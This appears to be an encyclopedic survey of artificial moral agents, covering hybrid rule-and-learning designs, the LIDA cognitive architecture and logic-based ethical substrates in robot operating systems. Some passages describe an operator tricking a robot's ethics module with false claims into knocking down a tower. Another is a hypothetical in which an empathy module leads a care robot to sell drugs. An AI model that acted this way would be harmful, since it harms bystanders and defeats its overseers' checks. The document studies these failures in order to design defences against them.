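# Cognitive architectures as platforms for hybrid artificial moral agents

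## Artificial moral agents and cognitive architectures

An artificial moral agent is a program or robot designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. From the late 2000s, a small group of researchers tried to build such agents by placing moral decisions inside a cognitive architecture rather than in a separate ethics program. A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind, with fixed parts for perception, memory, attention, learning and action. The researchers hoped that one system could then combine quick, learned, feeling-like reactions with a slower check against rules. The central collaboration was between Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind at Indiana University, and Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis whose group had developed an architecture called LIDA (Learning Intelligent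 Distribution Agent).

The phrase "artificial moral agent" is older than that collaboration. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, credits it to an article that Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published in 2000. The phrase sounds more ambitious than its users intended. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and took up the narrower engineering task of getting artificial agents "to act as if they were moral agents". In one of their examples, Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, and the card company's computer refused the purchase as suspicious. That refusal did little harm, but if a medical system turned down a life-saving operation by the same kind of reasoning, the patient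 could die.

The philosopher James Moor sorts machines into four kinds, summarised in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020). An assembly-line robot that replaces a worker has an ethical impact by doing its job. An autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers built it for safety, without explicitly programming ethics into the software. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to make decisions, and a full ethical agent can also justify its judgments, which so far only humans are thought to do. Artificial moral agents belong to the explicit kind. Tolmeijer and colleagues call them "ethical machines" instead, because philosophers disagree about what an agent is.

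In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) distinguishes operational from functional morality to explain why anyone would want an explicit agent, even if careful engineering can make an implicit one safe. Operational morality suits a machine that works in a closed setting with few options, because its designers can foresee the situations and fix the acceptable response to each. They cannot do this in an open setting, so the machine needs functional morality, which is some capacity of its own to notice what matters morally and choose accordingly.

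### Rules, learning, and a mixture of the two

Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, made it standard to classify approaches to supplying that capacity as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. The three approaches can be compared using a rule that Allen mentions in passing, "never borrow a tool without asking". Suppose a household robot's owner tells it to fix a dripping pipe, and the only wrench of the right size is in a neighbour's open garage.

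A top-down designer starts from stated rules, or from an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, and programs the robot to apply them. For example, a robot that needs someone else's wrench to fix a leaking pipe checks its plan against a rule about borrowing, finds nobody home to ask, and leaves the wrench where it is. The robot's owner can then find out why it did not fix the pipe. Allen considers the main strength of this approach to be that the ethical commitments are explicit and the rule that produced a decision also explains it.

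If the pipe bursts and water runs into the flat below, most people would take the neighbour's wrench and apologise later. The programmer can add an exception for emergencies, but then the robot has to know what counts as an emergency, whether the neighbour needs the wrench tonight, and how he is likely to feel about finding it gone. Every exception requires more knowledge. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, regard this as a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a decision and when one has gathered enough of them. They think it affects every top-down theory, because each requires knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of actions.

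Replacing the list of rules with a single principle does not help. Wallach pointed out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that a utilitarian robot would need to know a great deal about the world and about people, and do an enormous amount of computation, to find the act with the best overall result. Allen calls this a "computational black hole". Rules also conflict with each other, as the owner's instruction to fix the pipe does with the ban on borrowing. Isaac Asimov wrote many of his robot stories about conflicts among only three laws.

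Allen and colleagues noticed a limit to this argument. People also lack complete knowledge of consequences, and if a theory cannot be computed, it is unclear how it guides them either. Yet people use moral rules to good effect. The knowledge problem is therefore a reason not to use rules as a complete decision procedure, but they can still be part of one, and in closed settings they may be all that a machine needs.

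A bottom-up designer lets the robot learn by trial and error instead of giving it a rule about tools. Its trainers reward some actions and discourage others, and over time it comes to leave neighbours' belongings alone, perhaps with a sense of which neighbour does not mind. Researchers have also used simulated evolution, in which agents that behave well by some measure leave more copies. A robot developed in these ways can respond to situations its designers did not specify, even with limited information. Its drawbacks mirror those of the rule-follower. Allen notes that once a learned system is complex enough, why it acted as it did is often unclear.

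The more serious worry is that the robot may learn the wrong things. If its household raids the neighbour's garage whenever it likes, the robot learns to do the same as readily as it would learn good manners. It might also learn to respect the property only of people who resemble its owners. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, concede that quick intuitive judgments "may even be prejudices", and give the rejection of outsiders as their example. Allen and colleagues had already observed that moral upbringing is unreliable in humans, which leaves little reason to expect it to work better in machines. Wallach added in 2009 that the learning algorithms of the day fell far short of what very young children do. That objection weakens as algorithms improve, but the problem of bad teachers remains however well the robot learns.

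In a small experiment, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a simple neural network to classify cases such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" as acceptable or unacceptable. The results were mixed, and Wallach took them to indicate that such a network would probably also need top-down principles, both to classify cases accurately and to give reasons for its verdicts. A single simple network is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the results are consistent with the arguments for a hybrid approach.

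The hybrid approach combines learned responses and explicit rules in one agent. In Allen's account, training gives the robot sound reactions that settle most cases immediately. With little calculation, it takes the neighbour's wrench when the pipe bursts and leaves it when the pipe merely drips. Principles serve as a check on these reactions, often after the robot has acted. If the robot learns that the neighbour is a plumber who lost a day's work without the wrench, it should retrain the reaction or revise the principle. Allen compares the result to Aristotle's ethics, in which good character comes from practice, and contrasts it with Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, in which the rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, stay fixed. He also admits that this self-correction is a very hard problem, and perhaps the point where the whole project becomes science fiction.

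### Fast and slow judgment

Hybrid moral agents resemble the human mind as described by dual-process theory, in which judgment draws on a fast intuitive process and a slow deliberate one. Much of the evidence comes from dilemmas about a runaway train. Most people would throw a switch that diverts the train from five people towards one, but few would push a large man off a bridge to stop it, although both actions sacrifice one person to save five. On the usual dual-process account, the thought of pushing triggers a quick aversion, while the case for saving five comes from slower weighing of outcomes. Psychologists still argue about how to characterise the two processes. Describing them as emotion and reason is too crude, because the aversion depends on details of the act, and counting lives only motivates people who care about those lives.

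Top-down and bottom-up describe where an agent's values come from, whereas fast and slow describe how it reaches a particular decision. Learned values therefore need not belong to the fast process, or rules to the slow one, and researchers disagree about where rules fit. In the model of Wallach and colleagues, the fast process consists of feelings and habits. A rule normally enters during deliberation, as an objection to something the agent is already inclined to do. For example, the robot starts to reach for the wrench, then stops when the rule about borrowing comes to its attention.

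Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, nearly reverse this arrangement. In their account, following an established rule is typically fast thinking. A shopper who cannot afford an item leaves it on the shelf because stealing is wrong, and thinks no further. People use slow thinking to decide when to override the rule. They may consider outcomes, as when someone shoves a stranger out of the path of a train, or what the people concerned would agree to. Taking coffee from a colleague's desk may be all right if the colleague would consent, expecting to need the same favour some day, and the neighbour's wrench could be a similar case.

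Part of this disagreement is about timing. Wallach and colleagues allow a rule that has won often enough in deliberation to become a habit, which the agent then follows in a single quick step, so both accounts allow fast rules. Under time pressure, however, the first kind of agent falls back on its feelings and habits, while the second falls back on rigid rules. A designer has to choose between them, and the psychology does not settle the choice, because Awad and colleagues describe how people judge, which they say is a separate question from what is right.

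### From the hybrid to a general architecture

Most artificial intelligence programs of the 2000s had a single purpose, such as playing chess or trading currencies. The first ethics programs were also of this type. Michael and Susan Anderson, with a colleague, built one that advised on informed consent in medicine but could not address other moral questions. In a cognitive architecture, memory, attention and choice work together in the same way for every job, and the developer supplies the knowledge and goals that each job requires. An architecture is still not a single program that can do everything, because each agent built on LIDA, as Wallach and colleagues explain, needs its own sensors, motivations and means of acting.

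Four architectures come up repeatedly in this literature:

- Soar, by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, uses if-then rules to propose and choose steps towards a goal, and sets itself a subgoal when it gets stuck.
- ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson, joins a memory for facts to a store of if-then rules, and researchers use it to predict how long people take over a task and what mistakes they make.
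- CLARION, by Ron Sun, pairs an implicit level of learned associations with an explicit level of rules.
- LIDA follows global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's proposal that mental contents compete for attention and that the winner goes out to the whole system.

CLARION's two-level structure seems closest to the design of a hybrid moral agent. Wallach and Allen nonetheless worked with Franklin on LIDA. The three hesitated to call it more general or more powerful than competing architectures, but they expected it to be a more detailed and faithful model of human thinking.

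Wallach, Franklin and Allen turned to a cognitive architecture because the hybrid proposal didn't specify how to combine learning with rules. Wallach had warned in 2007 that a hybrid brings the new difficulty of integrating its parts, and his later work with Franklin required such a system to specify how its bottom-up and top-down processes interact. For the robot in the garage, a designer must decide where its learned values are stored, how they change, and what brings the rule about borrowing to its attention at the right moment. The designer must also decide when the robot should stop reacting and start deliberating, what ends the deliberation while the water is still rising, how the robot tries out a plan in imagination, and how it later checks whether the decision was a good one. The three researchers organised their account of moral decisions in LIDA around six groups of similar questions.

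Any agent has to divide its time between reacting and thinking, whether or not morality is involved, and developers of cognitive architectures claim to have already worked out how. For this reason, Wallach and colleagues wrote in 2011 that they preferred adapting existing models to "reinventing the wheel". They also believed that moral agents in social settings would need capacities beyond reasoning, such as emotions and an understanding of other minds, and the builders of general models had to provide for many of these anyway.

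A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Moral Machines*, the 2009 book in which Wallach and Allen set out their programme, objects that they give too little reason for taking human morality as the model, and adds that people find top-down systems easier to understand. The argument from interaction establishes only that somebody must specify how the parts of a hybrid work together. A purpose-built program with a learned component and a rule checker could also meet that requirement. Whether morality belongs in such a separate module or in the general machinery is itself disputed.

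### Described, implemented, tested

Writing on these systems can easily blur the difference between what a design would do and what a program does. Wallach, Franklin and Allen call LIDA a computational model because they have designed each module, and most of the processes, for implementation, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is "only partially implemented". Surveys can blur the difference too. Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers on 48 ethical machines, but they included systems that had either been implemented or been described in enough detail for someone else to implement them, so the figure of 48 is not a count of working programs.

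Claims about artificial moral agents can be sorted into three levels. A system is *described* when a text sets out how it would work, *implemented* when it runs as software, and *tested* when someone has run it against a stated measure of success. An article explaining how the robot would weigh the burst pipe against the neighbour's property describes a moral agent. A program that takes in the situation and returns a choice implements one. A test might compare the program's choices with those of several hundred people, using cases that the designers had not used to build it.

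The levels apply only to the moral capacity in question, and an architecture can rank higher in other respects. IDA, LIDA's predecessor, was working software that found new postings for US Navy sailors, but Wallach noted that it showed no specific capacity to deal with moral challenges. LIDA's proponents wrote that nobody could tell whether a complete version would have the acumen for moral agency "without actually building and testing the system".

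Choosing the measure is also difficult. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and the other by a machine. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. They saw several faults in this test, including that people often behave badly, so a machine could pass by behaving no better.

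## Arguments for and against building morality into a general architecture

The case for building morality into a general architecture predates any system to test, so it rests on argument. One argument is that moral decisions mostly need no special mechanisms. Another is that consciousness plays a part in them, and a third is based on how suddenly moral problems arise. Contrary to all three, some logicians want moral control in a separate layer beneath the robot's thinking.

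### Moral decisions as ordinary decisions

In their 2010 article, Wallach and colleagues define ethical decision making as choosing an action when principles, values and social norms play a central part in determining which actions are acceptable. It is therefore a kind of action selection, which any agent does constantly. Their second premise is that people seldom consult a moral theory, and much of what people value shows in habits, feelings and attitudes, which a general agent needs whether or not morality is involved. The third is that an architecture such as LIDA already has parts for making sense of a situation, recalling similar ones, choosing an action, and learning from the result. If these premises are right, many moral decisions can use the same parts as other decisions. Psychologists would call such moral cognition "domain-general".

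Wallach and colleagues allowed that some moral decisions may need extra mechanisms, or modified versions of the ordinary ones, and they left these out of the article. A LIDA agent would also need small processes that pick out morally relevant information, such as distress in someone's face or voice. Nobody had designed these, and the researchers said it remained to be seen whether they would differ from processes that look for plain facts. Much of the argument depends on the answer, because if a robot needs purpose-built detectors for distress, unfairness and broken promises, a good deal of its morality is in special parts even though its machinery for choosing is general.

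Psychology offers some independent support for the premise that human moral judgment uses general mechanisms. Computational neuroscientists, working largely apart from moral psychologists, had distinguished two ways of learning what to do. One attaches value directly to an action from past experience with it, and the other works out the action's value from a causal model of its outcomes. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) uses the same division to explain moral judgment. On this account, the aversion in the runaway-train dilemmas attaches to the act of pushing someone, and the case for saving five comes from the causal model. This does not favour LIDA in particular, which is a different proposal about what the general mechanisms are.

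Arguments like this can show that a design has a part for every task in a moral decision and that the parts fit together on paper, but not that the design works. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that their ideas for meeting LIDA's known difficulties were "only theories with no proof of concept", and that they did not know whether its way of building and evaluating scenarios would scale up to complex ones.

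### A role for consciousness

In 2011, Wallach and colleagues extended the argument to consciousness. They used the term in the functional sense of global workspace theory, which counts any content that is broadcast as conscious. An agent could be conscious in this sense without feeling anything.

They first widen the class of moral choices to include any choice influenced by consideration of its effects on others. They then point out that, besides applying norms, an agent in a complex setting must recognise that a situation is ethically significant, pick out the essential information, judge whether it has enough, and work out what other agents intend, all in the time available. These tasks require bringing together information from many sources, which LIDA does through its broadcast. They conclude that consciousness serves most if not all moral decisions, as it serves decisions in general,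 but grant that an agent without it can handle many situations by applying rules to the information at hand.

The conclusion is partly built into the model. In LIDA, almost every action follows a broadcast, except for emergency reactions and thoroughly practised habits, so almost every moral choice must too. An architecture without a workspace might combine the same information another way, but the article does not compare LIDA with one. The argument therefore shows that consciousness has a role in LIDA's moral decisions, but not that moral decisions require it.

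Wallach also hypothesized that consciousness and moral decision making evolved together. An animal might see a predator too far away to trigger flight. By keeping its attention on the predator, the animal may work out that the predator has just eaten, and go back to feeding its young while checking now and then. Wallach and colleagues count this as a moral decision because it involves a kind of valuing. But the animal is weighing up a danger and needn't consider others, so the case doesn't fit their own definition of a moral choice. The example gives a plausible account of why sustained attention helps when information is ambiguous, but it has little connection to morality.

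The article ends with the claim that machine consciousness and machine ethics are "joined at the hip". Torrance (2014), a philosopher who works on both, points out that this claim is mainly about how to model moral decisions. He takes up the broader question of which machines merit moral consideration, either as agents or as beings to whom others owe something. In earlier work he had argued that only biological organisms can be sentient, and that a machine without sentience lacks the empathy a moral agent needs. Wallach and colleagues answer that many moral challenges don't call for empathy, although a machine without it may fail at some that do. They accept that if Torrance is right about biology, silicon agents will never get past "a kind of deductive empathy", which would still be useful in a robot that has to detect when it is hurting someone.

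### Moral problems without warning

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz also favors integration, but for more practical reasons. People expect those around them to follow norms, and a robot that works among people and ignores those norms may harm them. Scheutz (2016) also argues in *The Need for Moral Competency in Autonomous Agent Architectures* that an ordinary situation can turn into a moral one at any time. For example, a robot tightening a pipe faces a moral problem once a child reaches in beside the wrench. Designers therefore cannot identify all the moral situations in advance and assign them to a specialist component, so Scheutz concludes that moral capacities have to be integrated throughout the architecture.

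The last step is open to question. If moral problems can come up anywhere, the agent has to check for them everywhere, but a single layer that every action passes through could do that too. Integration has an advantage only if such a layer would lack something that the rest of the agent has. Gordon Briggs of Tufts, Scheutz's university, gives a good reason to think it would.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans unless it belongs to the robot's operator. A flawless ethical module for this rule is trivial to write, and the robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot knocks the tower down because its designers did not program it to infer that driving forward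 would do so. After they fix this, the operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. They make the robot trust its sensors over what it hears, so the operator says that the owner has just given the tower away. Finally, they build a robot that stops believing anyone who has given it an improper order. This robot resists every trick, but it is useless to an honest user who mixed up the towers and wants to explain the mistake.

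In the successful tricks, the module reasons correctly from bad inputs. This is a strong argument against relying on an ethical module alone, and it doesn't depend on exotic dilemmas. It is a weaker argument for a general architecture, which would also need to know the consequences of actions and to tell when a user is lying and when they are confused. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that LIDA had no theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others believe and intend, though they thought its existing parts might support one. The argument that robots need integrated moral capacities is sound, but Scheutz wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017) that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence.

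### Ethics in the operating system

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) opens with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company uses robots to look after dying patients and buys them a "deep-empathy" module from another firm. One patient has leukaemia and at most three months to live, and his six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. The robot finds a television drama among his things about a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer who makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. The empathy module decides that this is right and instructs the robot to do the same. In a second story, terrorists steal a military robot whose ethical controls sit above the operating system, and remove the controls.

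Both stories lead to the requirement that every robot's operating system contain an "ethical substrate" between all its higher-level thinking and its sensors and motors. The substrate would have to approve each action the robot plans, and ideally it would also vet every change to the robot's software. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes a similar arrangement, with a base layer that nobody can remove or modify and modules on top that can be added or removed.

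Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain the check using deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. Ob(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, and Im(*p*), "*p* is impermissible", is short for Ob(not-*p*). Each module comes with lists of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a store of what it knows. A cautious designer could check each module separately for contradictions, but some contradictions appear only when modules work together. In their example, the empathy module contributes a duty to take care of the patient's needs. An information-gathering module contributes two facts, that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn it. The robot's own knowledge supplies the rest:

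- taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money;
- to give money, the robot must have money;
- to have money, it must sell drugs or do something else that is legal;
- selling drugs is illegal.

The designers have also forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when checked separately, because neither contains all the premises. Together, the premises commit the robot to selling drugs and also forbid it, and a standard automated theorem prover found the contradiction. This corrected Bringsjord's earlier work. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) had proposed that robots perform only those actions that someone can prove permissible in a logic chosen by humans. By 2015 Bringsjord grouped that approach with the module-by-module checks.

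In an example small enough to write out by hand, the theorem prover shows that the global check can catch something the local one misses. But the check can use only the premises it has. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention in a footnote that the empathy module might instead invent a new addictive drug that no law covers. The premise about illegality would then no longer apply, and the same check would find nothing wrong. Repairing a contradiction raises a similar difficulty. They suggest looking for the smallest change that makes the premises consistent again, but deleting either the fact that the patient needs money or the ban on illegal acts would do this. Each is a single deletion, so the robot cannot determine which one is morally acceptable by counting changes.

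### Coverage, checkability and faults

An ethical substrate would check every action before it reached the motors, and no module could bypass it. But it depends on other parts of the robot to describe the situation correctly, as Briggs's soda can example illustrates, and if the robot never recognises that someone needs help, there may be no plan to help for the substrate to approve. An integrated agent could respond as soon as it perceived someone's distress, before it had any plan. Wallach and colleagues also value being able to keep adding processes that look for morally relevant features, without having to list in advance every consideration that might matter. However, the agent could still respond only to features that somebody had given it the means to detect.

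The separate layer is easier to check, at least in principle, because it can produce a proof of the conflict when it blocks an action. In a LIDA agent, choices would come out of a competition among many processes whose strengths change with experience. No single component would contain the agent's morality, so deciding whether to trust it would depend mostly on testing its behaviour.

However, that advantage depends on every module having an accurate logical description of what it knows and requires. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume this even for modules that work by neural network or by "throwing darts at a wall". Writing or generating such a description is hard for a learned system whose reasons are obscure to its own makers. Engineers would also have to verify the substrate itself. Teams had recently made progress in proving that the core of an operating system has certain desirable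 properties, but an ethical substrate would need far more expressive logics, and very few people are trained to do this work. Because of the shortage, DARPA, the US military research agency, was funding computer games whose players would unknowingly do part of the verification.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions about protection from faults from the same property, that modules can be replaced. Wallach and colleagues consider it a strength of LIDA that its designers could replace one memory module with a better one from another laboratory, provided that the inputs and outputs fit. The company in the story relied on the same property when it bought its empathy module. In an integrated agent, a new part may alter what the agent notices or feels, and so how it treats people, with no independent layer to catch the change. A substrate could reject the new part, or at least flag a conflict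 that its logic can express. It would do less against a broken sensor that reports a red tower as green.

The substrate also has to be built at the level its designers specify. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. They compare ethical controls in higher-level software to the speed limiters in cars, which owners can often disable with instructions from the internet. The ethical reasoner they were developing at the time, for a robot platform used in a joint project with Scheutz's laboratory, did not meet this requirement either. The platform would consult the reasoner only in situations that seemed ethically charged, so the platform first had to detect that an ordinary situation had become a moral one. Scheutz bases his argument for integration on this same problem.

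A robot could have both integrated moral capacities and a substrate, and the operating-system requirement explicitly allows higher-level systems to enforce their own ethics. The two designs still conflict over which part makes the final decision. When the pipe bursts, a robot with good general judgment may decide to take the neighbour's wrench, but a substrate that forbids illegal acts would stop it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that a blanket ban on illegal acts "may not always be proper". If designers let the higher level overrule the ban, the robot can deal with the emergency, but a faulty empathy module can also overrule the ban.

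### Autonomy and temptation

In 2010, Wallach and colleagues listed several objections they expected. Neuroscientists might complain that a model made of modules misses the complexity of the brain. Moral philosophers might say that a LIDA agent doesn't really engage in moral reflection because it lacks autonomy or will in Immanuel Kant's sense. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had argued that making a moral decision requires appreciating the tension between self-interest and the needs of others, and that this appreciation would be extremely hard to build into a machine. Wallach and colleagues replied only that moral behaviour does not come from one or two dedicated mechanisms, and that a model of how many mechanisms work together would still be useful. This reply addresses the belief in a single moral faculty, but none of the objections depends on that belief.

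For Kant, an autonomous agent acts on a moral law that it gives itself through reason. A LIDA agent would instead get its values from its designers and its training, and would keep or drop them according to how its actions turned out. The best available reply is to claim only functional morality for the agent, the standard that Wallach and colleagues took up again in 2011. A hospital might reasonably ask for no more than that. But this reply concedes that the agent lacks Kantian autonomy, and it is in tension with the end of the 2011 article, where they look forward to machines worthy of being considered full moral agents. The part of the design closest to Kantian self-government is an agent's reflection on whether its own moral rules are good, which Wallach and colleagues said in 2010 went beyond anything yet implemented in LIDA.

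McDermott's more specific objection concerns temptation. Anderson and Anderson (2011) explain that in his model of an ethical dilemma, a person knows what is right, but self-interest, or the interest of someone they care about, inclines them to do something else. Machines, it seems, cannot experience such dilemmas. LIDA's design does allow for this kind of conflict, because feelings would motivate the agent and a remembered rule could prompt an objection to what it wanted to do. But Wallach and colleagues also call the LIDA model "morally neutral", and say that an agent built on it might well act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. Concern for others would have to come from training, which in 2011 they likened to teaching a young adult to be considerate. They had shown how the agent might represent a conflict between a desire and a rule, but not that it would grasp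 why another person's needs should count against the desire.

It isn't obvious that a robot ought to be capable of being tempted. A robot with no interests of its own would leave the neighbour's wrench alone without having to overcome any temptation, and the result for the neighbour would be the same. If the engineering aim is to get machines to act as if they were moral agents, a simple rule checker has an advantage here over an agent driven by feelings. To satisfy McDermott, the designers of a human-like architecture would have to give their robot desires strong enough to tempt it to do what it knows is wrong, and then rely on its training to hold it back.

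## How LIDA is designed to make a fast moral choice

Wallach and colleagues expect a LIDA agent to make nearly all its choices, including most moral ones, in a single quick round of sensing, attending and acting, which they call a cognitive cycle. Weighing rules against each other takes many cycles, so within a single cycle the agent's values can affect its choice only through its feelings.

### Global workspace theory

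LIDA's designers based the cycle on the action-perception cycle from psychology and neuroscience, in which an agent repeatedly senses its surroundings, interprets them and acts. They took the attention phase from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Baars published in 1988. In this theory, the nervous system consists of many specialised processes that run at the same time, mostly unconsciously. Some form temporary coalitions that compete for attention. The winning coalition's contents occupy a "global workspace", and the system broadcasts them to all the other processes, so any process with something to contribute can respond.

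*The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) repeats Baars's comparison of the mind to a theatre. A spotlight of attention falls on one part of the stage, and only what it lights up is conscious. An audience of experts sits in the dark and watches the lit part.

This arrangement suits an agent that senses far more than it can act on. The agent can process sights, sounds and memories in parallel, but it attends to only one thing at a time. The broadcast lets it draw on abilities that weren't involved in noticing the event. The broadcast also controls learning, because a LIDA agent learns only from what it has attended to.

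### From a cry for help to an action

Suppose the household robot has borrowed the wrench and is tightening the pipe when someone on the stairs shouts for help. In *Motivations, Values and Emotions*, Franklin and Ramamurthy trace a similar case through the cycle, in which a schoolboy steps into a corridor, sees a bully coming towards him, and steps back into the classroom. The robot's cycle would follow the same course. The strengths below are invented, and simple addition stands in for whatever formula a programmer would choose.

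The shout first reaches sensory memory, where feature detectors pick out simple properties such as loudness and pitch. These activate nodes in perceptual memory, a network that represents objects, people, categories, actions and feelings, with links for the relations between them. Each node has a base-level activation, which reflects how useful it has been in the past, and a current activation, which reflects how relevant it is now. When the two together pass a threshold, the node joins the percept, the agent's first interpretation of what it senses. The robot's percept contains nodes for a human voice and a call for help. It also contains distress at someone else's pain, because training has linked that feeling to such calls.

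The percept passes to the workspace, a short-term store where the agent builds a model of its current situation, which still includes the pipe and the wrench from earlier cycles. (This workspace is separate from the global workspace, where coalitions compete.) The percept then cues two memory systems. Transient episodic memory keeps events for a few hours or a day, such as where someone parked this morning, and it returns the neighbour's trip upstairs ten minutes ago. Declarative memory lasts much longer and returns the neighbour's fall last winter. Small programs called structure-building codelets connect these pieces, so the robot's model now includes the possibility that the neighbour has fallen again.

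The model contains too much to act on at once. Each attention codelet, also a small program, searches it for one kind of content and builds a coalition around what it finds. Franklin, Madl and colleagues explain in *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* that a coalition's strength depends on the activation of its contents, how well they match what the codelet looks for, and the codelet's own base-level activation, which rises when its coalitions win. After a very strong broadcast, all the codelets assign less strength to their coalitions for a while.

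In the robot's case, the coalition about the shout gets 0.3 from the voice and the memories of the neighbour, 0.3 from the distress, and 0.2 from its codelet, for a total of 0.8. The coalition about the pipe reaches 0.6, so the shout wins. Without the distress, the shout would have had only 0.5, and the robot would have kept attending to the pipe.

LIDA starts this competition when one coalition is strong enough, when many moderate ones are strong enough together, or when too much time has passed without a new coalition or a broadcast. It then broadcasts the winning coalition's contents to almost every part of the system. The most important recipient for action is procedural memory, which stores action templates. Each template holds a context, an action, an expected result, and an estimate of how likely the action is to produce that result.

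LIDA copies each template whose context overlaps enough with the broadcast and fills in the details. "Go to a person who needs help" becomes "go to the neighbour on the stairs", with a strength of 0.7, and "ask what is wrong" gets 0.5. Both include distress in their contexts, so the robot's distress has strengthened them. "Keep tightening the pipe" is left over from an earlier cycle at 0.4. The action selection module chooses the strongest suitable action, and sensory-motor memory turns it into movements, so the robot sets off for the stairs. The system also creates an expectation codelet, which monitors the result so that the robot can learn from it.

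Wallach and colleagues describe such a choice as "consciously mediated". The robot is conscious of the shout in the functional sense, but the selection is unconscious. They compare it to turning left at a junction on a familiar route, where a driver has to notice the street but doesn't have to think about turning. The robot does not deliberate about whether it ought to help. The neighbour's interests affect the choice only through the strength of a feeling and the actions that the robot has learned to associate with it.

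### How long a cycle takes

Wallach and colleagues estimate that a human cycle takes roughly 300 milliseconds. Madl and colleagues estimate the length of each part from recordings of brain activity and experiments that briefly disrupt that activity. A person recognises a stimulus after 80 to 100 milliseconds at best, and the broadcast begins 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus. Selecting an action takes another 60 to 110 milliseconds, so a whole cycle takes between 260 and 390 milliseconds.

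LIDA's cycles overlap, so a person can fit five to ten into a second, instead of the about three that would fit if each had to finish before the next began. While the robot is choosing to go to the stairs, it's already processing the next sound. Only the broadcasts and action selections have to happen one at a time.

These figures are estimates for people, and Wallach and colleagues say that none of the neuroscientific evidence for such cycles is conclusive. The figures matter mainly to the claim that LIDA faithfully models human thinking, since a robot could run the same steps at whatever speed its hardware allowed. They have no bearing on whether the robot's choices are good.

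### Feelings as values

Each feeling node has a fixed valence, either positive or negative, and only its strength varies. A diver's distress at running out of air and relief at the first breath are therefore separate nodes. Several feelings can be active at once, as when someone on a roller coaster is both frightened and exhilarated. LIDA's designers treat emotions as feelings about something. Thirst is just a feeling, but shame is an emotion because a person is ashamed of something. The robot's distress about the neighbour is an emotion for the same reason.

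Feelings are the only source of motivation in LIDA. Franklin and Ramamurthy call them a "common currency" for values, because they let very different concerns compete on one scale. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) argue in *LIDA* that feelings are also more flexible than instructions. A hungry agent can learn many ways of satisfying its hunger, so nobody has to specify what it should eat in each situation. An agent that has learned to fear one thing can also fear something similar.

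In the competition for attention, the strength of a feeling appears to matter more than whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Fear helps draw the schoolboy's attention to the bully, just as delight would help draw it to a friend. When the agent chooses an action, the feeling strengthens any template whose context includes that feeling. The robot's response to distress therefore depends on what it has learned to do when distressed. If its strongest template for distress is to get away from the source, hearing the neighbour more clearly will make it more likely to leave.

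Social norms could also influence the fast process. Franklin and colleagues proposed in 2014 that special codelets assign emotions by appraising a situation. The appraisal would cover how relevant the situation is, what it implies for the agent's goals, whether the agent can cope with it, and how other members of its group would react. Ignoring a call for help might then produce shame before the robot had thought about any rule. But working out whether the agent can cope may take several cycles, so a fast choice would have to rely on appraisals remembered from similar cases. The group's reactions would also be a poor moral guide if its values were bad. McCall, Franklin and colleagues later included appraisal in a wider system of motivation for LIDA, together with attraction, aversion, planning and alarms, in *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (2020).

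### Habits and alarms

Some actions need even less attention than a single-cycle choice. A runner on an empty pavement can listen to music because each stride triggers the next, with only an occasional glance to check the way ahead. In LIDA this is an automatized action, which develops as practice reduces the need for attention between steps. The robot's turns of the wrench could become automatized, leaving its attention free for the stairs. Considerate habits, such as closing doors quietly at night, could become automatized too. But the agent may miss a reason to stop while a habit runs without attention.

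LIDA uses alarms to respond to sudden danger, much as a driver often brakes and turns the wheel before becoming aware that a car has cut in. Perceptual memory recognises a pattern that the agent has learned to treat as dangerous and activates an action template directly, without waiting for the workspace or the broadcast, while the ordinary cycle continues. Wallach and colleagues suggest that alarms operate in under 50 milliseconds. If a child's hand appeared beside the wrench, it might trigger an alarm that made the robot stop turning before it had attended to the hand.

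LIDA's designers describe two routes for an alarm. In the 2010 article, the alarm also bypasses action selection, so no other action can compete with it. In the tutorial by Franklin and colleagues, it may stop briefly in the workspace to gather more details, then immediately sets off a competition in action selection, where its strength gives it a large advantage. Under the 2010 version, a false alarm, such as a shadow that looked like a hand, might make the robot drop a heavy pipe on someone.

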